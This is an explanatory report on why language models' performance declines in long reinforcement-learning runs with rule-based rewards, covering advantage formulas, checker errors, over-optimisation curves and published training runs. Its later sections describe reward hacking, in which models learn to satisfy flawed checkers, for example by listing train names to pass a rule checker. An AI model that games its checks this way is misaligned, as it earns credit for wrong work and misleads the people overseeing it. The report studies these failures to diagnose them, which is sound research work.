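# Why performance can decline when language models are trained for long on rule-based rewards

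## How rule-based rewards train a language model, and how a decline is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program compares it with a known solution or runs it against tests, and the result becomes a numerical reward. Training then adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely. The method spread through the AI industry after OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in a run of 10,400 steps. Long runs on record, including a scaling experiment at Tencent, have had mixed results. In some, performance rises, becomes unstable and then falls as training continues.

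"Rule-based reward" here means a reward that a program computes by matching strings or running unit tests. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) uses the term differently, for a technique in which a language model scores answers against safety rules.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and it writes an answer by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, summarizes training as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions and updating the model to make the correct ones more likely. The number of passes over the questions varies widely. DeepSeek's run made 1.6 passes over its question set, whereas Lambert describes training with hundreds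 or thousands of passes over a few questions.

In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out its working and puts the answer, 77, in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. A short pattern-matching program extracts the contents of the box, compares them with the stored answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The working above the box has no effect on the reward. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests. If the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, three tests might check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10, and the model is rewarded if the function passes all three. DeepSeek added a format reward of equal weight, which the model received for placing its reasoning between designated tags.

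A reward of 1 means little until one knows how the other answers to the same question fared. The training program therefore scores each answer against its group, which gives the answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all the answers sampled for that question. If four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the accepted answer and lowers that of the other three. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so the update raises the probability of bad steps in an accepted answer as well as good ones.

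When all four rewards in a group are equal, whether all 1 or all 0, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training is saturated when most groups are like this. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of questions for which every sampled answer was correct grew throughout training, so fewer questions contributed to each update and the updates became noisier. They addressed this by sampling until the batch contained only groups with mixed results.

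Dividing by the standard deviation gives each accepted answer a larger advantage when the checker accepts fewer answers in the group. If it accepts a share p of them, each accepted answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). DeepSeek and Yu and colleagues both sampled 16 answers per question. If the checker accepts eight of the 16, each of the eight gets an advantage of 1, but if it accepts only one, that answer gets 3.87. The larger advantage helps the model learn from its first solution to a hard problem, but it also reinforces a wrong answer more strongly when that is the only one the checker accepts. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division, which gives less weight to those hard problems.

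### From advantage to update

The formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm built mostly from older methods. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. *Back to Basics* (2024) gives the formula for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which uses the average reward of the other answers as that baseline. In the group of four above, the RLOO advantages would be 1 and −1/3. Up to a constant factor, these are GRPO's advantages without the division by the standard deviation.

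Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move the policy. It divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The token's gradient becomes zero if the advantage is positive and this ratio is above 1 + ε, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1 − ε. GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces PPO's value network, a second model that predicts the reward, with the group's average reward. The ratio is only meaningful if its denominator is the probability with which the token was sampled, which it may not be when one program generates the answers and another computes the updates.

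DAPO modifies GRPO in several ways, including the sampling of mixed groups and a change to the clip. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, whereas a token at 0.9 has a bound of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Likely tokens can therefore become nearly certain while unlikely ones stay rare. Yu and colleagues raised ε to 0.28 for the upper bound and kept it at 0.2 for the lower one.

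They did so because of a fall in entropy, the standard measure of how varied a policy's outputs are. For a single token, it is the sum of −p ln p over the possible choices. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. In the team's first runs, entropy dropped quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. Identical answers earn identical rewards, so low entropy leads directly to saturation. High entropy can also be a bad sign, since Yu and colleagues associate it with gibberish and repetition.

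Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each step, and many trainers add a KL penalty to limit how far it moves in total. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one at the start of training. It is the log-probability of an answer under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference, averaged over answers the policy writes. The trainer multiplies the divergence by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the objective. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited the distance from a recent policy rather than from the starting model. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. According to Lambert, many other teams also removed it as runs grew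 longer and the reward seemed less open to over-optimisation.

### Checker errors and the three curves

A checker can reward a wrong answer (false acceptance) or reject a right one (false rejection). A "Fibonacci" function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs and zero for everything else would be falsely accepted, because it passes all of Lambert's tests. A program that compares strings would falsely reject "0.5" if the stored answer is "1/2". To limit such parsing problems, Yu and colleagues rewrote their questions so that every answer is an integer. Where the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question asks the model to write the answer as k − m√n and give k + m + n, which is 19. This creates a small risk of false acceptance, because a model that wrongly arrives at 10 − 3√6 also reports 19.

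Either error directly affects the advantage. If the checker accepts only one answer in a group of four and that answer is wrong, the wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.73. If two answers are right but the checker rejects one of them, the rejected answer gets −0.58, the same as the wrong ones.

A training run has three curves that can diverge. The trained reward is the average score the checker gives, and it is the only one that training directly raises. True correctness is the share of answers that are actually right. The held-out score is performance on questions kept out of training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tracks both trained reward and true correctness on sums of decimal numbers, for which a perfect checker is easy to build. Most tasks have no perfect checker, so trainers use an imperfect one. When both curves refer to the same answers, the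 gap between them is the share of false acceptances minus the share of false rejections. The gap can therefore be zero even when the checker makes many errors of both kinds.

The held-out score can also diverge from the trained reward because of overfitting. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on their training set often had little correlation with accuracy on the validation set, which they attributed to overfitting. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimisation. A model that overfits fails to apply what it has learned to new questions, even though the measure is sound. Over-optimisation occurs when the measure itself is wrong, on old and new questions alike, and continued training raises the trained reward while true correctness falls. Lambert also uses "over-optimisation" more loosely for any case in which learning too much from one reward lowers performance outside the training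 distribution. A held-out score needs a grader as well, and if that grader is the same sort of string-matching program, a change in how the model formats its answers can lower the score even when the answers are still correct.

Most held-out scores are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of estimating it. Draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

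pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Their programming model solved 28.8% of a set of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Imagine one policy that solves every question half the time, and another that always solves half the questions and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 is 99.9% for the first and 50% for the second. Training that turns the first policy into something like the second, with a few points of pass@1 on top, looks like progress on one curve and like damage on the other.

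Some apparent declines are only noise. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and if a model solves each of them half the time, its score on a single attempt at the test has a standard deviation of about nine points. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.6 points. A five-point dip is meaningful in such an average but could easily be chance in a single attempt.

A training run can fall short in several ways, which need separate terms because their causes differ. In slow training, true correctness rises more slowly than it would with an accurate checker but reaches about the same level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off permanently at a lower level. Egashira and colleagues use "collapse" for any run in which true correctness eventually falls, and "complete collapse" where it ends near random guessing. For this report, it is more useful to call a fall that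 leaves the model competent a "decline" and to reserve "collapse" for a fall to near chance. All of these terms describe true correctness, so any of these outcomes can occur while the trained reward is close to its maximum.

### The over-optimisation curve, and why programs were expected to escape it

The best-known measurement of how trained reward diverges from true quality predates RLVR. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy is optimised hard against such a model. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers.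 They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy while recording both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

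R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and if the formula holds that far out, the whole gain is gone by the time d is 2.7 times larger. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty did not help in the way one might hope: at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The team warned that this last result could depend on their settings.

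Gao and colleagues also showed that simple noise cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise that is normally distributed or bounded, selecting for a high proxy score still selects for a high true score, though less efficiently, and the gold curve should keep rising. The curve can turn down only if the proxy's errors have some structure that optimisation can exploit.

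Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since worked out how the safe distance depends on data. In their model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A trainer should therefore increase the budget only as fast as that logarithm. Ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, so under this model, extending the distance within which a learned reward is safe takes much more data. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the law closely.

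A program check seemed to avoid this problem. Nobody estimates the rule "the box contains 77" from a sample of human opinions, so there is no estimation error for the policy to exploit, and the rule applies in the same way to strange answers as to ordinary ones. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which outputs earn reward without deserving it. For the same reason, it used preference models only in the last 400 of a later stage's 1,700 steps. Yu and colleagues chose a rule on similar grounds. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes pipelines without a trained reward model as simpler and usually more stable, and Lambert calls models robust to over-optimisation in mathematics and code.

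The argument is reasonable, but it rests mostly on cases where learned reward models failed, which are weaker evidence that programs hold up. Gao's proxies also stayed fixed while the policy trained against them. They failed because their scores diverged from the gold score on the answers the policy had learned to write, and a program that reads only the contents of a box, or runs only three tests, can also grade answers wrongly. Programs should hold up as long as the policy keeps writing answers that they grade accurately. Many teams dropped the KL penalty, which let the policy move far from the answers on which anyone had tested the program.

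## The reported declines, and the runs that did not decline

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published account of a decline under a rule-based reward. The Tencent team aimed to extend RLVR from mathematics and code to subjects such as medicine, law and economics, where the right answer is often a phrase. In a scaling experiment, they trained the same model separately with a string-matching rule and with a learned checker. Scores rose and then fell under the rule, but kept rising under the learned checker.

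### The Tencent experiment

The questions came from two collections of Chinese exam material, which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translated into English. One held 773,000 school mathematics questions, and the other held 638,000 college-level questions from at least 48 subjects. The college-level questions were originally multiple choice, but Su and colleagues removed the wrong options so that the model had to write the answer itself. One philosophy question quotes Laozi on knowing the world without leaving home, and the reference answer is that his view "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding".

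The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, trained with RLOO. The rule gave a reward of 1 if the reference text appeared in the policy's answer and 0 otherwise. The KL penalty, measured against the starting model, had a coefficient of 0.01, ten times DeepSeek's.

The learned checker also had 7 billion parameters. The team had a larger Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, decide whether each of 160,000 answers matched its reference, then trained the checker to reproduce those decisions. The checker's task is easier than the one Gao and colleagues gave their reward models, because the checker is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether another answer matches it.

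The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly as training went on.

| Training examples | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, learned checker | Multi-subject, rule | Multi-subject, learned checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 43.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 40,000 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 80,000 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
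| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

Under the rule-based reward, the multi-subject score starts to decline earlier than the mathematics score. Mathematics improves until 60,000 examples, slips a little, and then loses almost ten points between 80,000 and 100,000. The multi-subject score falls at the second measurement and at every one after it. By the end, mathematics has lost more than half of its peak gain and the multi-subject score more than four-fifths, though both remain above the untrained model. All three school levels and all five subject groups lose between about 7 and 13 points.

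Chance in the test questions cannot explain falls of this size, because with 9,000 mathematics questions and 6,000 multi-subject ones, the standard error of each score is about half a point. A separate run on 30,000 examples with the same algorithm and rule scored 58.5 and 26.3, close to the 20,000-example row, so the early figures look repeatable. The later rows have no second run for comparison, so a single unlucky run could in principle explain the final drop.

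The decline also came early. 100,000 examples make about 780 batches at the batch size of 128 questions that the paper lists for its main experiments. Those experiments used each question once. If the scaling experiment did too, the policy had little chance to memorise its training questions, which makes ordinary overfitting a less likely explanation.

### What the experiment leaves open

Su and colleagues take the result as evidence of "inherent scalability advantages" for model-based rewards. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one rule and one learned checker, especially as the rule suited the data badly. Reference answers in the mathematics test set averaged 34 words for elementary school, 36 for middle school and 54 for high school, because many include working or cover several sub-questions. The average in MATH, a standard benchmark of competition problems, is 1.3 words. Hardly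 any answer will contain a 50-word reference word for word, so the policy usually learns nothing from such a question. A single-digit reference, however, can appear in an answer by accident.

The team tried a second rule, which gave partial reward according to how many words the answer shared with the reference. After 30,000 examples with RLOO, the model trained with this rule scored 44.6 on mathematics and 16.6 on the other subjects, barely better than no training. Two rule-based rewards can therefore be very different.

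The paper reports the decline without testing a cause. It gives held-out scores but no curve for the trained reward, the entropy or the length of answers. Without the trained reward, readers cannot tell whether the decline was over-optimisation. If that reward, the share of answers containing the reference text, was still rising at 100,000 examples, the model had probably learned to satisfy the rule without answering correctly. If it fell as well, something else went wrong with the training.

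The grading is a further difficulty because the grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was also the model whose decisions the learned checker had been trained to reproduce. One of the two policies was therefore trained on rewards from a close copy of its grader. Su and colleagues compared the grader with GPT-4o and found strong agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 on mathematics and 0.88 on the other subjects. However, they break the mathematics figure down by school level and not by stage of training, so it is weak evidence of how well the grader judged the answers that the policy wrote late in the rule-based run.

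The grader also saw only the last non-empty line of each answer and was instructed to reject anything unclear or incomplete. The learned checker read only the last line too, so training with it favored responses that ended with a clear statement of the answer. The rule, as the paper describes it, only required the reference text to appear somewhere in the response. Some of the gap between the two policies could therefore come from differences in layout. Layout could explain a decline only if it changed gradually during training. A decline could also occur if responses grew until they reached 1,024 tokens, again the limit in the main experiments, and lost their last lines. To find out, someone would have to regrade the full responses from each stage.

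*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) later found a similar pattern when comparing RLVR with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On many benchmarks, RLVR improved the model early and then levelled off or made it worse, while gains from rubric rewards usually lasted longer. This makes it less likely that the Tencent result was a fluke, but it does not identify the cause either.

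### Declines under other kinds of reward

Performance can also decline when the reward is learned. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph in which the reward from a preference model rises during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. DeepSeek had trained that preference model on 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions, using its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge which answer in each pair was better. The paper describes the result as reward hacking. That is plausible, but the graph has no independent measure of helpfulness, which the reward was meant to track. A policy could become more helpful in conversation and still lose some of its programming ability because it is being trained on something else.

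A cleaner case comes from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which studies rewards that a model generates from its own confidence, without stored answers. In the simplest version, the policy answers a question several times and the program rewards the answers that match the most common one. Ordinary RLVR uses the same matching, but compares answers with the known solution.

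The mathematics shows why this has to go wrong for some questions. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and β the weight of the KL penalty. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, starting from the latest policy, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

so each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates cover only part of that distance, but they go in the same direction. Provided the majority answer stays the same, the policy ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is right.

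He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with majority-vote rewards on about 17,000 mathematics questions, and trained a second copy on the true answers for comparison. At first, the majority-vote model matched or beat the other on three competition benchmarks. As training continued, its reward kept rising while both the accuracy of the reward and the benchmark scores fell. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, and the researchers could detect it because they had the true answers. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

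Rewards based on other measures of confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made the policy's answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a model that repeats itself assigns high probability to its next token.

He and colleagues found that majority-vote policies stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 128 or fewer questions, but degraded with 512 or more. They then trained a policy on 32 questions for which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps the policy's majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet its scores on two competition benchmarks had improved. They attribute this to how little the policy had changed overall. In the ordinary 32-question run, the KL divergence reached only 0.057, about half of what it reached with 512 questions.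 A policy can evidently learn wrong answers to a few questions without becoming worse at mathematics, so a high rate of false acceptance does not by itself predict a fall in the held-out score.

### When the trained reward falls too

In some runs the reward itself starts to fall, so over-optimisation cannot describe that stage. *Solvent* (2026) trained a model to plan multi-step syntheses of molecules. Over the first 49 updates, the average reward rose from −0.255 to 0.569, the average response shrank from 22,900 tokens to 6,100, and the share of responses cut off by the length limit fell from 43% to almost zero. Further training reversed all three trends. The team went back to the checkpoint from update 49 to collect data for the next stage. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, the reward rose throughout, from 0.274 to 0.484, and the entropy held steady.

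Performance can also decline after the reward has almost stopped providing a training signal. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) extended a standard run from 3,072 updates to 4,608. Average pass@8 across five domains barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.434, but in Python programming it fell from 0.338 to 0.182. Only 1.5% of the Python updates contained any signal from newly sampled answers. The Python drop may partly reflect a loss of variety, since it was measured with pass@8, and pass@1 could have changed much less.

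### Long runs that kept their gains

The longest successful run in this section is DeepSeek's, which lasted 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards. At 32 questions per step, the policy was trained on about 333,000 questions, more than three times as many as in the Tencent experiment. However, the conditions changed during the run. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and performance rose sharply.

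In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for a delayed decline. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to reproduce charts by writing plotting code. A program computes the reward by comparing the new chart with the original on text, layout, style and colour, weighted equally. The program uses fixed neural networks to read text and outline shapes, so the reward is not purely rule-based, but it was not trained on preferences. The team extended a run to 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, and had GPT-4o score the charts independently. The reward and GPT-4o's score rose together, but after step 1,500 GPT-4o's score slipped from 3.6 to 3.5, which Duan and colleagues call a mild plateau.

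GPT-4o is a weak judge on this benchmark, which has many multi-panel charts. On complex charts, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human judgments, compared with 0.71 on simple ones. The program's scores correlated somewhat better with human judgments on the complex charts, at 0.46. A real fall in quality on these charts could have gone unnoticed.

In the same project, when the reward came from a learned judge, the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose quickly to near its maximum while the evaluation scores stayed low and flat. In the Tencent result, by contrast, the learned checker did better than the program. Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people much less than the program did, even on simple charts (0.43 against 0.72). How well a reward tracks quality seems to matter more than whether it is learned or written as a program.

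The choice of algorithm also mattered. Duan and colleagues trained three models from the same starting checkpoint with the same reward program. They used standard PPO for one, standard GRPO for another, and their own method, which gives separate credit to each step of a revision, for the third. On the multi-panel benchmark, 98.8% of the plotting programs ran without errors after training with their method, compared with 57.1% after PPO and 49.7% after GRPO. The rate for the starting checkpoint was 96.5% or 89.4%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, so by either figure PPO and GRPO made the model far worse at writing working code.

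In NVIDIA's work on prolonged training, performance also both declined and improved under the same set of checkers. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours, over eight successive runs, on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When the team simply extended the first run, the score on Codeforces problems dropped sharply. They then did a "hard reset", which makes a recent policy the new reference for the KL penalty and clears the optimiser's stored state. They kept the tasks and other settings the same, and scores began to improve again.

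That recovery is hard to explain if the checkers were the whole problem, since they had not changed. It is unclear which part of the reset helped, because the team reset the reference and the optimiser together. In the third run, answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop, so the next runs penalised answers that did not end properly. Later runs used more samples per question and then a longer context. The team decided when to intervene by watching a validation set that included parts of the final benchmarks, which probably inflated the final scores slightly.

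The best-known version of this approach is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes it as a run of about 2,000 steps that relied on a KL penalty, policy resets and entropy control to stay stable. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a later ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps and continued training it in two ways. In the run that kept the original 16 samples per question, the mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08 after 225 more steps and was 62.02 after 535. The score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 61.29 to 62.10 and then fell to 61.45, while the code score improved slightly throughout. Liu and colleagues call this stagnation and degradation, but all three scores were still above their level at step 3,000. The result is closer to a plateau than to the ten-point fall at Tencent.

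With 512 samples per question, all three scores kept rising, reaching 63.03 for mathematics, 54.20 for code and 63.09 for puzzles after 191 steps. Larger groups are less likely to be all correct or all wrong, and the share of samples that training could use rose from 41% to 62%. Other settings also changed. Each step used fewer questions but eight times as many answers in total, and the team raised the learning rate by a factor of about 2.8 to match. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, has since combined the two approaches by following a prolonged stage with one that used larger groups.

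*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used up to about six times ProRL's compute and found that held-out performance followed an S-shaped curve. Such a curve rises and levels off without turning down, so a good fit implies that there was no substantial decline within the range measured. However, the held-out questions came from the same distribution as the training questions, and performance on other kinds of question could have changed differently. *T1* (2026), an agent that carries out tasks in a command-line terminal, improved from 49.4% to 64.0% on a held-out benchmark by step 110. This is encouraging, but 110 steps is a short period of training, and the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each task changes the score by more than one percentage point.

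### How general the decline is

There is no fixed length of training after which performance declines. The mathematics score at Tencent peaked at around 470 batches, performance in *Solvent* began to fall after 49 updates, and the NVIDIA model's performance was still roughly level after 3,500 steps. These counts are not directly comparable, because a step covers 32 questions at DeepSeek and 512 in ProRL.

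The published record is also biased in both directions. In the Tencent, rubric, BroRL and mode-collapse comparisons, the declining run is the baseline for a proposed remedy and may have been tuned less than the new method. But teams that want a good model stop before the decline or go back to an earlier checkpoint, as the *Solvent* team did, and most of these failed continuations are probably never published. DeepSeek and NVIDIA repeatedly changed the reference policy and made other adjustments during their long runs, so those runs are good evidence that a decline can be avoided, but much weaker evidence that performance would have held up without the adjustments.

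My reading of this record would be that declines are common in long runs but do not follow from rule-based rewards as such.

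## The view that the model learns to exploit a flawed checker

On this view, performance declines because training works as designed but relies on a flawed checker. Each update makes accepted answers more likely, so if the checker accepts some wrong answers, the policy learns to give more of those too. This alone does not explain a decline, because the policy could give more wrongly accepted answers and more correct ones at the same time, with both replacing answers that the checker rejects. It is also necessary to explain why wrongly accepted answers would start to replace correct ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the condition under which this happens and gives the most precise version of the over-optimisation account.

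### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues divide answers into correct, wrongly accepted and rejected ones. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, so false rejection cannot cause any fall in correctness. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. An answer is then correct with probability p(1 − q) and wrongly accepted with probability pq. The average reward is p, regardless of q.

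To keep the mathematics manageable, they treat training as gradient flow, in which the policy's parameters move continuously in whichever direction raises p fastest, without any sampling noise. Under gradient flow, p never falls. Correctness changes at the rate (1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt, so it falls whenever

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left-hand side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right-hand side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more answers.

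Suppose that during training, correct answers fall from 50% to 45% of the total and wrongly accepted ones rise from 5% to 35%. The acceptance rate then rises from 55% to 80%, and q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 9% to 44%. If q had stayed at 9%, the 25-point rise in acceptance would have added about 23 points of correctness. At the final acceptance rate of 80%, the rise in q removes about 28 points, for a net loss of five. Most of the new wrongly accepted answers replaced rejected ones, so the reward could rise by 25 points without a large loss of correct answers.

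### Why exploitation can feed itself

Whether q grows depends on how the three groups of answers are related in the policy's parameters. For each group, there is a direction in which the parameters can move to raise the group's log-probability fastest. Call these directions c for correct answers, w for wrongly accepted ones and n for rejected ones. Moya and colleagues follow z = ln(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds that an accepted answer is wrong, which rises exactly when q does. Its rate of change is

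dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [(w − c)·(c − n) + q‖w − c‖²]

They call the term q‖w − c‖² "hack bias". It arises because wrongly accepted answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers. It is never negative, and for fixed w and c it grows with q. The term (w − c)·(c − n) is "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. If it is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, q shrinks.

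Leakage can occur, for example, when a user asks for an explanation containing exactly five numbers and the checker only counts the numbers. The rejected answers explain the subject but contain too many or too few numbers. The correct answers explain it and contain five, while the wrongly accepted ones consist of five numbers and nothing else. Training that gives more weight to the count moves the policy from rejected answers to correct ones, but if it continues in the same direction, the policy stops explaining the subject.

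Exploitation can reinforce itself because the policy is trained on answers it generates. Accepted answers to the same question all get the same advantage, so if two of eight accepted answers use a shortcut, the shortcut gets a quarter of the positive advantage, and if six do, it gets three-quarters. As the shortcut becomes more common, more of each batch reinforces it. The reward doesn't counteract this, since the checker gives accepted answers the same score whether or not they use the shortcut.

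The simplest case Moya and colleagues consider is a single question with one answer of each kind, where each answer has its own parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so q grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. The accepted answer that is already more common therefore displaces the other. A rare shortcut would disappear on its own, and the rise from 9% to 44% in the earlier example could not happen. For q to grow from 9%, leakage has to be positive or very close to zero. That is possible in a language model because all its answers depend on the same parameters.

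The team also simulated a small neural network that chooses among fixed answers to eight questions, with acceptance starting at two-thirds. When q started at 10%, reward and correctness both rose for the whole run. When it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout. When it started at 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as in the Tencent curves. The checker, the questions and the reward rule stayed the same throughout, so a delayed decline does not require anything to break partway through training.

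Unlike gradient flow, real training uses sampled answers, finite steps and an optimiser that rescales the gradient, so Moya and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt contained a table for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and a string of six digits to convert into twelve. The checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also included a "hint" that ended in the correct two digits but had at least one error before them, so a policy that copied the hint earned the full reward.

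Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, sampling eight answers to each of two questions per round. On test questions, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, q, therefore rose from 56% to 98%. All five runs showed the same pattern, and with a different starting mixture, correctness ended at 0.5%. When training also used true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, correctness rose above 95%, which shows that the model could learn the task.

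The experiment confirms that GRPO can destroy correctness quickly, here after only 320 sampled answers. But the researchers put the shortcut in every prompt and taught the model to use it, and q was above one half before reinforcement learning began. The result therefore gives little evidence of how often ordinary training reaches that point.

### Shortcuts that models find during training

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied a shortcut that nobody had shown the model. Each task describes a set of trains and their cars and labels some trains as eastbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains in the task and compares the results with the labels, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the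 team renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails.

They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, for about 500 steps each. One copy got its reward from the original checker and the other from the stricter checker with renaming. With the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the stricter checker, no gap appeared. The runs differed only in the checker, so this is good evidence that the flaw caused the shortcut and that a model can train for hundreds of steps before it starts using a shortcut.

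However, the stricter score levelled off after step 250 instead of falling. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the two sides of the inequality were roughly equal. The extra reward came from wrongly accepted answers, while the share of real rules stayed about the same. By the definitions used so far, this is reward exploitation with a plateau, not over-optimisation in the strict sense.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 of these tasks. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, used the shortcut on 368 tasks, 331 of them in the harder half, where it rarely found a real rule. Cheating raises the reward without lowering correctness if a model does it only on questions it would have got wrong anyway, which might explain why correctness can hold steady. GPT-5 mini used the shortcut on none of the tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and on about 80 at its highest. None of the models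 trained without RLVR used it. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so these comparisons show only an association.

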